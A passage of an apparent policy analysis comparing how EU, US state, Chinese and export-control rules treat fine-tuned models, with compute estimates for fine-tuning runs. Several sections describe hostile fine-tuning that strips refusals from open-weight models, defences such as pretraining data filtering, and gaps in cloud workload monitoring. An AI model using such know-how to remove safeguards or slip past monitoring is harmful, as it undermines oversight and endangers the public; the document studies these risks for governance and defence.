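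The definition leaves the same gap as the European rule when an outsider does the further training. If the company with the 9 × 10²⁵ model publishes the weights and an outsider adds the 2 × 10²⁵ operations, neither is a frontier developer.

### What the original developer owes

Before releasing a frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of one, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report listing the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments.

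In the example, the original developer doesn't have to produce a new report for the firm's assistant, because it isn't releasing the assistant. A developer that trains an adapter on its own model may have to produce one, depending on whether the new version is "substantially modified", not on the amount of compute used. Each large developer's framework must describe how the company decides this.

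If the adapter weakens refusals, the firm still has no duty under SB 53. The original developer has a stronger reason to plan for such changes. The law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "modification", so publishing weights counts as deployment. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers the foreseeable risk that a deployment will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A thorough assessment of an open-weight model should therefore consider copies without safeguards. But SB 53 doesn't expressly require this, and mostly holds large developers to the commitments in their own frameworks.

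Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. One kind is an "unauthorized" modification of the weights that results in death or injury. An open licence authorizes modification, so ordinary fine-tuning falls outside this definition unless the licence forbids the particular change. An adapter in a separate file might not count as a modification of the weights. Another kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, whoever caused it. The developer must report such harm only if it involves one of its own frontier models, and it is unclear whether a copy modified by someone else counts as one.

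An older California law, AB 2013 of 2024, does cover the example firm. According to CalMatters, a developer must post documentation about the training data when it offers Californians a generative AI system or "a substantial modification" to one. The law has no compute threshold, and it counts fine-tuning that materially changes how a system works as a substantial modification. The firm would probably have to describe its customer letters on its website. If the adapter weakened refusals, the firm would have to describe the data that caused this, but AB 2013 would not require it to test the model or restore the safeguards.

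### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 count later fine-tuning in nearly the same words as California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as following one template. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after an amendment that the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, but its framework and audit duties do not begin until 2028.

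Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's amendment removed the original act's separate provision for knowledge distillation. A distilled model now falls under the act only if its own training passes 10²⁶ operations.

The amended act, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also preserves a large developer's ability to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" is responsible for a harm. If the example firm's weakened assistant contributed to a disaster, the original developer could argue that the firm was responsible, although the act gives the firm no duties.

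Illinois came close to settling who is responsible for a modified model. In May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), under which a company that trained a frontier model would not be the frontier developer of a version created by an unaffiliated person. The person who made the new version would be its frontier developer if they met the definition for that version.

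The Senate passed the bill two days later without those sentences, and the enacted law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, omits them too. The successive versions contain no explanation for the change. Legislators may have thought the point obvious, or may have wanted to leave the original developer's responsibility open.

The enacted Illinois definition covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which include the original run. It also omits California's reference to compute that "the person has used", so it is slightly easier to argue that the example firm is a frontier developer in Illinois. Even if that argument succeeded, the firm's revenue is far below $500 million, so its main duties would be a transparency report and incident reports.

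A federal law could replace all three state laws. The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White say New York's act is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to pass one federal law instead of many state ones. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, said when he signed SB 315 that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. California may also revise its definitions. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and align them with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes.

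### SB 1047, the bill that named derivatives

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. A copy of such a model was either a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer had duties, or a new covered model, for which whoever modified it had duties.

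| Change to a covered model | Status of the result | Who had the duties |
|---|---|---|
| None | Derivative | Original developer |
| Combining it with other software | Derivative | Original developer |
| Fine-tuning with 3 × 10²⁵ operations or more, for over $10 million | New covered model | Modifier |
| Fine-tuning with less than that, for over $10 million | Derivative | Original developer |
| Fine-tuning for $10 million or less | Not listed | Unclear |

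The last row is probably a drafting mistake. Foley (2024) describes an earlier version that treated every copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations as a derivative. Later amendments added the $10 million test to both definitions, which spared small modifiers but also seems to have excluded the copies that were cheapest to make. If an Nvidia H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, $10 million buys about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Read literally, the clause covered only fine-tuning runs between 9 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

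The example firm would have had no duties under SB 1047. *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi's detailed commentary on the bill, gives the same reading for anyone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning. The original developer's position would have depended on how the firm stored the adapter. If the firm kept the adapter in a separate file, it would still be running an unmodified copy of the base model, which is on the bill's list of derivatives. If it merged the adapter into the weights, it would be running a cheaply fine-tuned copy, which isn't on the list. The assistant gives essentially the same answers in both cases, so a court would have had good reason not to apply the wording literally.

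SB 1047 was also the only American text discussed here that mentioned removing safeguards. It defined "post-training modification" to include "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior of the model", regardless of cost. Before training a covered model, the developer had to write a protocol for testing the risks of such modifications. Before releasing the model, the developer had to take reasonable care to prevent it and its derivatives from causing mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or harm of similar gravity. So the developer of an open-weight model had to consider before release what the model could do once somebody weakened its refusals, even if the adapter cost only a few dollars to train.

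The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024, full text in AGORA) allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation that caused harm, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. The bill also voided any contract that shifted this liability to users in exchange for access to the model, so an open-weight licence couldn't have made the example firm liable in the developer's place.

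### The objections from open-weight developers

Critics said that SB 1047 would hold developers responsible for things they could not foresee or control. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that no developer can predict every use of a model. She also warned that requiring developers to be able to shut models down would discourage people from building on open ones. Meta also opposed the bill.

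The final text addressed part of this criticism. The shutdown and incident-reporting duties covered only derivatives that the developer controlled, not copies on other people's computers. Developers had to take reasonable care, but they didn't have to guarantee that nobody would misuse a copy. The bill also excluded harm that the developer's own model had not materially enabled.

The remaining duty was still harder on open-weight developers than on others. A company that offers its model only through its own service can refuse fine-tuning requests or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer can do neither after release, so it has to take reasonable care before publication. If tests showed that brief fine-tuning could make a model dangerous, the bill might have prevented its publication. Supporters can reply that publication is irreversible, which is a reason to test thoroughly first.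 Whether the rule would have blocked many useful models depends on how often fine-tuning uncovers abilities that dangerous, which nobody could have known in 2024.

Others thought the bill regulated the wrong thing. Pillsbury describes the dispute as being over whether laws should regulate models and their developers or the uses of the technology. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. That objection applies equally to SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

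### China's rules for services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They do not cover a company that trains a model only for its own staff.

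The measures regulate "pre-training" and "optimization training" together, and optimization training includes fine-tuning. A provider must use lawful data and a lawful base model, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. These duties apply regardless of how much compute the training uses, so they cover a rank-16 adapter as well as a model trained from scratch.

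If the example firm sells its assistant to the Chinese public, the firm is the provider and is responsible for what the assistant writes. If the assistant produces illegal content, the firm must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The measures list further training among the corrections, so they can require fine-tuning as well as regulate it.

Services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people also need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. In practice, an app that directly calls another company's filed model can use a simpler procedure, registering with the local internet office, and must display the model's name and filing number. A firm that has changed the model with its own adapter no longer offers the model on file, so it probably needs its own filing. This is less clear if the company that filed the model also hosts the customer's adapter.

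In February 2024, a technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee set out what the assessment covered. Providers using another company's base model had to choose one that was on file with regulators, which ruled out many foreign open-weight models. Providers also needed a bank of at least 500 questions that the service should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. When tested on a sample of each, the service had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

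An adapter that weakens refusals could therefore make a Chinese service fail its assessment, however little compute the training used. The questions a service should refuse include ones about overthrowing the political system, so an adapter that made a model discuss Chinese politics more freely could cause the same failure as one that made it help with weapons.

### Who can prevent the harm

The argument for making the provider responsible, as China does, is that the provider knows what it changed and can test the finished product, while the original developer can test only the modifications it thinks of. But this approach can burden small firms. In China, the ten-person firm might need a security assessment for an assistant that differs from the base model only in tone. SB 53 avoids this burden but, subject to ordinary liability law, leaves the firm free to weaken the model's refusals without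 testing the result.

None of these rules deals well with a person who trains an adapter and uploads only the file. That person is far below California's threshold. They offer no service that generates content, so China's measures probably don't apply to them until somebody runs the adapter for the public. Under SB 1047, the original developer would at least have had to consider such an adapter before publishing the weights.

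## How much compute a fine-tuning run uses, including one that removes safeguards

A person who trains an adapter at home and uploads the file stays far below every compute threshold in force. The gap can be calculated from the number of weights the model uses for each token, the number of tokens in the training text, and the number of operations per weight per token.

### Operations per weight

In a matrix product, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. LoRA with checkpointing makes three such products with the frozen weights, so a whole run takes about

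C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of active weights and D the number of training tokens. In most models every weight is active. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many groups of weights, so its P can be a small fraction of its size.

The European Commission's formula for full training also uses a factor of 6, but it counts the weight gradient instead of the recomputation. With checkpointing, the factor for full training rises to 8. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, measured 8.32 when they trained language models from scratch, and attributed most of the excess over 6 to checkpointing. For LoRA, the factor falls from 6 to 4 if the chip has enough memory to store the activations instead of recomputing them.

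A two-sided forward-only step, such as MeZO's, also takes 4, because it runs the same text through the model twice. Evolution strategies take 2 for each token that a copy of the model reads or writes, so their total depends on the number of copies and how many questions each one answers.

The formula leaves out some of the compute. A rank-16 adapter's own matrix multiplications add about 1%. Attention compares each token with the earlier ones, which adds roughly 2% to a forward pass of Llama 3.1 8B at 1,000 tokens and 13% at 8,000. Padding can add more. Li and Ding found that 21 to 53% of the positions in padded batches from seven language tasks were empty, so a chip that processes them may do twice the necessary work. Trial runs to find good settings can multiply the total several times, and researchers rarely report them all.

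### Five runs against the thresholds

The lowest compute threshold for modified models in the European and American rules is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a third of 10²³. The EU falls back on it for an ordinary model when the modifier can't find out how much compute was used to train it. The last column of the table shows how many runs of each kind would add up to this threshold.

| Run | Active weights | Tokens | FLOP per weight and token | Total FLOP | Runs to reach 3.3 × 10²² |
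|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One night of LoRA training on a phone | 4 billion | 1.48 million | 6 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 940,000 |
| MeZO, 20,000 steps on film records | 4 billion | 110 million | 4 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 19,000 |
| LoRA on a large mixture-of-experts model (illustration) | 49 billion | 10 million | 6 | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 11,000 |
| Evolution strategies on Countdown, at most | 1.5 billion | 3.1 billion | 2 | 9.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3,600 |
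| Longest adversarial run in *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | 305 million | 6 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2,600 |

Zheng and colleagues completed the phone run on two OnePlus models. About 940,000 phones would each have to train for one night to reach the threshold. The number rises to about 1.6 million if the calculation leaves out recomputation, which the Commission excludes, and counts only the 3.6 billion weights in the frozen matrices.

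The EU's fallback threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, 100 times the lowest threshold, and a phone would need 94 million nights to reach it. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, 3,000 times the lowest, which would take a phone 2.8 billion nights.

The MeZO and phone rows are for models of the same size, but the MeZO run takes about 50 times as many operations because it needs many more steps.

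*Deep Ignorance* studies defences, and its adversarial runs tested how much hostile fine-tuning a model could withstand. Two of the four runs trained every weight and two trained LoRA adapters. The total in the table depends on its assumptions. A full run with checkpointing at the measured rate of 8.32 would take 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs for "these attacks". At half the chips' peak speed, that is 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is close to the total for four runs with checkpointing but several times too much for one, so the hours probably cover all four.

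Training the same 6.9-billion-weight language model from scratch took 3.14 × 10²² FLOP, including recomputation. This is slightly less than the lowest European compute threshold for modifying a language model.

### The argument that thresholds miss safeguard removal

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, retraining can disable the safeguards of open-weight models, and this takes little compute compared with the original training.

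Critics of compute thresholds argue that the compute used to modify a model doesn't show whether its safeguards are still in place. Thresholds are useful because large training runs produce capable models, but developers add safeguards afterwards, as a thin layer over abilities the model already has. In the critics' view, a small amount of further training can therefore remove the safeguards.

A firm that trains an adapter for a 70-billion-weight model on 30 million tokens of customer letters uses 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the same as the longest adversarial run in the table. A compute threshold low enough to catch that adversarial run would therefore also catch the firm's. The argument still depends on its claims about capability and about how thin safeguards are, and recent work on defences gives some reason to doubt both.

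### Capability and training compute

More compute produces more capable models only if the mixture of training text stays the same. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights after removing medical content, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training text. When they removed individual medical tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The models trained on filtered text also did no better than chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

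The figure of 7,000 is probably an extrapolation. The smallest unfiltered model has about a thirtieth as many weights as the largest. If the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, as is usual for models that make the best use of their compute, the smallest took about 1/870 as much compute as the largest. A model trained with 1/7,000 as much would be smaller than any that Rathi and Radford trained. The gap is very large even if the exact number is wrong, and it grew with model size.

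Two models trained with the same number of FLOP can differ greatly in their ability in one subject. A regulator can still use total compute to decide which models deserve attention, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular model has a particular dangerous ability. Developers who filter their training data well may fairly complain that a compute threshold ignores this.

### Safeguards added late and safeguards built in

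A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text. Refusal training is a thin safeguard because it only teaches the model to withhold some of that knowledge. Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning techniques have turned out to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

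Developers of defences often report that they resist hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). When other researchers test the same defences, the best last several hundred steps, a few percent of the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*. The review concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make them harder to remove.

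The main defense against fine-tuning that removes safeguards is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining text, because a model that never learned the material doesn't depend on easily removed safeguards to withhold it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents on biology topics that could contribute to weapons, and their stricter filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Building and running their most compute-intensive filter took 0.83% as much compute as training the model. They tested the models on relatively harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When the models judged each possible answer separately, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the strictly filtered one 24.4%, which is about chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions the scores were 43.0% and 35.4%, so the filtered model still did better than guessing. General knowledge hardly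 changed.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial training, more than ten times as many as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a similar tenfold advantage over unlearning in their medical models. Their result is more independent support than the review that praises *Deep Ignorance*, because Casper and O'Brien worked on both the review and the paper.

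Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering but not for simple tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests, which need little specialised knowledge. They also cite a test on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, in which one version of filtering was ineffective. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that appears in the prompt. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weaker than other open models of their size and had not been trained to follow instructions, so the paper's result may not apply to the most capable models.

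The explanation for the resistance is also disputed. In an October preprint, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that missing knowledge doesn't account for the resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance* and can't by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn. They don't dispute that the filtered models know less at release. If they are right, though, the 305 million tokens are weak evidence of how much hostile training a filtered model could withstand.

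So safeguards are not always thin, but the ones that run deepest cover only some dangers, and refusals remain easy to train away.

### When removal would show up in the compute

According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, tamper-resistant training aims to make removing a safeguard almost as much work as retraining the model. If developers achieved this, high compute use would become a useful sign that someone had removed safeguards, because doing so would take close to the EU's one-third threshold.

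No published fine-tuning run comes near a third of the original model's training compute. The longest adversarial run in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, while the original training used 550 billion. A third of that is about 183 billion, or 600 times as many as the adversarial run used. Even training once on all the documents filtered out of the original data would take only about a twelfth of the original compute, assuming they were of average length and so held about 46 billion tokens.

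*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a defence that blocks the training signal from inputs the model processes as harmful. The developer sets a cut-off before release. A stricter cut-off would make the model safer but less able to learn anything new, and so less useful to the many people who download open-weight models to fine-tune them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) discusses training methods that steer dangerous knowledge into a chosen set of weights, which the developer can then remove before release. Errors in sorting the training text are a weakness of plain filtering, but these methods can tolerate some of them.

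O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training data may be a bigger obstacle than compute. They concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. The biology documents and tests they used belong to a larger collection, which also covers cybersecurity and cost its creators more than $200,000. Genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. If data is the bigger obstacle, that supports the critics of compute thresholds, because a FLOP count would leave out an attacker's largest cost.

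The policy paper *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists hardware measures as one response to safeguard removal: verifiable logs of training runs, and caps on compute for work without such logs. A cap would have to be very low to prevent safeguard removal. One Nvidia H100 at half its peak speed performs 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations in about seven hours, so a cap at that level would also stop much ordinary fine-tuning and inference.

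A developer can instead test what a model would do without its safeguards before publishing the weights, much as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reported that versions fine-tuned for harmful purposes did not reach its threshold for high capability. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. A stronger attempt might have found more, but this kind of test addresses the danger directly, which a count of operations can't do.

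### Models too large for a phone

The large-model run in the table uses about 80 times as much compute as one night on a phone. At the speed Zheng's phones sustained, it would take about 27 days.

Memory rules it out much sooner. At 4 bits each, 49 billion active weights take 24.5 GB, and the device must also hold the inactive ones, because the next token may need them. On Zheng's 16 GB phone, the matrices alone of a 9-billion-weight model took 8.87 of the 10.2 GB available. Federated training across many phones doesn't help if each phone must hold the whole model. Keeping the weights in storage, as Song and Tang did at Apple, saves memory but makes every step much slower.

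Memory currently limits phones to models of a few billion weights, however much compute the phones have. It restricts servers much less, because a server that already runs a large model has room for all its weights, and forward-only training needs little memory beyond that. An inference server could therefore carry out the 49-billion-weight run if its software allowed changes to the adapters.

The limit also doesn't depend on FLOP, so any rule that relied on it would have to refer to memory. Memory sizes grow and compression improves, so the largest model that fits on a phone is likely to keep growing too.

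### Counting analog multiplication

Legal definitions of compute are hard to apply to analog chips. The EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as a mathematical operation or assignment that involves floating-point numbers. California's SB 53 also counts integer operations, but an analog array's multiplications are neither floating-point nor integer operations.

Read literally, these definitions would count only the digital work done beside the analog arrays. If the arrays did all the products with frozen weights, only the rank-16 adapter's share would count, about 1% of the total. The count for the 49-billion-weight run would drop from 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to about 3 × 10¹⁶, less than a phone can do overnight, even though the adapter would learn from the same text through products of the same size.

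A regulator could instead count the digital operations that would give the same result. One reading of a 512 by 512 tile is equivalent to 524,288 FLOP. At 128 to 512 nanoseconds per reading, the tile performs the equivalent of 1 to 4 trillion FLOP per second, which a regulator could put into the Commission's hardware formula. The analog result's lower precision is no reason to reduce the count, since the Commission already counts low-precision and high-precision operations equally.

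Counting compute from the model is simpler than counting the chip's operations. The formula 6 × P × D needs only the number of weights (P) and tokens (D), so it gives the same total for a GPU, an analog array or an optical chip. A one-sentence definition based on the model's arithmetic would cover all three.

The gap doesn't affect fine-tuning in practice today, because adapter runs use thousands of times less compute than the thresholds on either reading. It would matter if legislators set a much lower threshold for modifications, or if someone trained a very large model on analog hardware.

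## Chip export controls and proposals for inference-only hardware

Adapter runs use too little compute to reach any legal threshold, but governments can also control the hardware. The United States restricts exports of fast AI chips. Researchers have proposed monitoring by cloud companies, a treaty that limits training, and chips that could run models but not train large ones. Most of these measures target the training of new, very capable models. The question here is whether they would also stop someone from modifying an existing model, or at least alert somebody to it.

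### What the export rules measure

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses two main numbers to decide which chips need an export licence. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 15,824. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

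The strictest category in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covers chips that score at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A second category, which requires licences for exports to fewer countries, covers chips that score at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Chips that score below 1,600 are in neither category.

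| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural processor in the OnePlus 13T phone | 4.65 (measured) | 16 | 74 |
| Laptop neural processor (illustration) | 50 | 8 | 400 |
| Taalas HC1 | 272 (estimate) | 8 (assumed) | 2,176 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |

The phone's theoretical peak may be higher than its measured speed, but even ten times the measured speed would be below 1,600. Phones and ordinary laptops, including the phones on which Zheng and colleagues trained adapters, are therefore far below the limits. SIA (2025), the trade association of American chip makers, complained that the controls also covered consumer products, so it probably meant fast graphics cards.

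Small inference cards can fall above or below the export control thresholds. The estimate for the HC1, the chip with a model fixed in its circuits, is based on its speed of 17,000 tokens per second and two operations per weight for each token. At 8 bits, its density is 2.7 and it falls in neither control category. At 16 bits, its score would be 4,352 and its density 5.3, which would put it in the second category. Its actual peak could be higher if the chip can serve several users at once. Its classification does not depend on whether it can train models.

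The limits apply to chips with "digital processing units". On a literal reading, only the digital processors beside an analog memory array would count, as they would under the legal definitions of training compute.

The first version of the controls, from October 2022, also set a threshold for interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. Interconnect bandwidth matters far more for training a large model across thousands of chips than for running the model. BIS dropped this threshold a year later and added one for performance density to prevent buyers from combining many smaller chips, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). The change also removed the only criterion that came close to separating training chips from inference chips.

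The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also controlled exports of some high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips, since December 2024. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) lets officials consider an application to export chips to China case by case if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such applications. Nvidia's H200 falls below both limits.

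A bandwidth limit restricts text generation more than fine-tuning. At 6,500 GB per second, an 8-billion-weight model stored at 4 bits can generate at most about 1,600 tokens per second for one user, because the chip must read all the weights for each token. In a fine-tuning step, the chip processes hundreds or thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. Memory capacity constrains the fine-tuning of a large model more than bandwidth does. Applicants must report the capacity of the memory packaged with the chip, but the January rule doesn't limit it.

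One licence condition in the January rule applies to modified models. If the buyer rents out the chips, the applicant must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission. The condition has no minimum amount of compute, so it seems to cover even a small adapter. But it restricts only who may receive the adapter, and it applies only to chips exported under these licences.

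### Rented chips since November 2026

BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 largely ends that position for advanced chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million points of total processing performance. The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

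The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts using them for such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027.

The limit of twelve million points equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The longest adversarial run in *Deep Ignorance* took 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which 750 such chips would perform in about 35 seconds at half their peak speed. A customer that rents a few chips to fine-tune a model is far below the limit.

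The limit applies to capacity, whether the customer uses it to train a new model, adapt an old one or answer questions. The rule's only exception based on type of work is for systems used exclusively to recommend products or content, and it requires an online report. The exception therefore relies on a declared use, with no technical test of what the chips are doing.

### How the Diffusion Rule treated fine-tuned weights

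The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to regulating the modification of models directly. Besides chips, it covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, a count that included later fine-tuning but not the collection of training data. Exporting these weights to any country would have required a licence, with exceptions for trusted companies in allied countries.

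The rule exempted published weights altogether. It also exempted versions that somebody had trained further, up to the higher of two allowances:

- 2 × 10²⁵ additional operations
- a quarter of the operations needed to match the most advanced published model

The second allowance would have exceeded the first once matching the best open model took more than 8 × 10²⁵ operations. The first was already about 1.5 million times the compute of the longest adversarial run, so no known fine-tuning run would have made an open-weight model subject to the export controls. An adapter that weakened the model's safeguards could have been exported as freely as one trained on customer letters.

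For closed models, by contrast, a note on foreign-made models said that fine-tuning or compressing a controlled model on hardware outside the controls, such as a laptop, would not change the model's legal status. This avoided the main weakness of the chip limits, because a copy's status depended on where it came from and not on what hardware changed it. The note did not settle the status of an adapter sent separately from the base model.

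One reason the Bureau of Industry and Security gave for controlling model weights was that people who have the weights can more easily remove a model's safeguards. It sought to keep closed weights away from untrusted users. For open models, it judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now" and promised to keep monitoring those risks.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rescission removed the export category for model weights. The January 2026 licence condition on weights trained on exported chips is narrower, and it treats a fine-tuned copy of a powerful closed model the same as any other weights.

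### Chips in small fixed groups

In 2024, researchers at RAND proposed a way to export capable chips without letting buyers use them to train very large models. Each chip would exchange data at high speed only with a small, fixed group of other chips. A group could run a model, but a buyer could not combine many groups into a training cluster.

The proposal relies on a difference in how much data chips exchange during inference and training. When a model is split across several chips for inference, each chip passes on only its layers' results. In full training across thousands of chips, the chips have to combine their gradients for every weight at every step, which comes to 16 GB per step for an 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits.

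Fine-tuning with an adapter needs much less communication. A rank-16 adapter for the same model has 84 MB of gradients, and a single group of chips can usually handle the whole run. A group of eight H100s running at half their peak speed would finish the longest adversarial run in about 55 minutes. The restriction would neither prevent nor record that run. It would still hold back the large training runs it was designed to limit, because the same eight chips would need about 800 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

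Calling these chips "inference-only" would therefore be misleading. They could not train large models from scratch, but any group with enough memory could still use them to fine-tune the models it runs.

Other proposals would build controls into the chip. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, describes operating licences, in which a security module on the chip keeps it working only while a manufacturer or regulator renews a digital key. Withdrawing the key would stop all work on the chip, including fine-tuning. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) presents using chips for verification as a way to support responsible development. A chip that kept a trustworthy record of its work could in principle record a fine-tuning run, which a limit on chip-to-chip links can't do. Someone would still have to decide which of the many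 ordinary runs to investigate.

### Telling training from serving in the cloud

Cloud companies might be able to detect fine-tuning without any change to the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that these companies classify their customers' workloads, mainly to find the training of the most advanced models. Coarse methods could use data that companies already collect for billing. More precise methods could apply fixed technical criteria or a machine-learning classifier to measurements from the machines. Customers could also declare their workloads, and the company could compare these declarations with the measurements.

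These methods depend on training looking different from serving, and the difference is clearest at the largest scale. A frontier training run keeps thousands of closely linked chips busy for weeks, whereas serving consists of many independent requests that follow users' demand. A fine-tuning run that takes one H100 seven hours fits neither pattern. Heim and colleagues' diagram of a model's life puts fine-tuning in a separate stage, "enhancement", between training and deployment. A classifier with only two categories would have to assign a fine-tuning run to one of them. Forward-only training through a serving engine is even harder to classify because it consists of inference requests.

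Classifying workloads remains an open technical problem, even for large runs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved both reliable classification from high-level customer data and classification that still works when customers try to hide their activity.

If a cloud company hosted 100,000 fine-tuning jobs a month and ten of them removed safeguards, a classifier that identified fine-tuning perfectly would flag all 100,000. To find the ten, the company would have to look at the training data or test the resulting models, which raises privacy problems and takes much more work.

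A company that offers fine-tuning as a service knows which jobs are fine-tuning because customers upload a dataset and ask for a modified model, so it doesn't need a classifier to detect them. It can also screen the data and test the modified model before handing it over. Workload classification matters more for companies that rent out bare chips and see only how busy the chips are.

### A treaty limit on post-training

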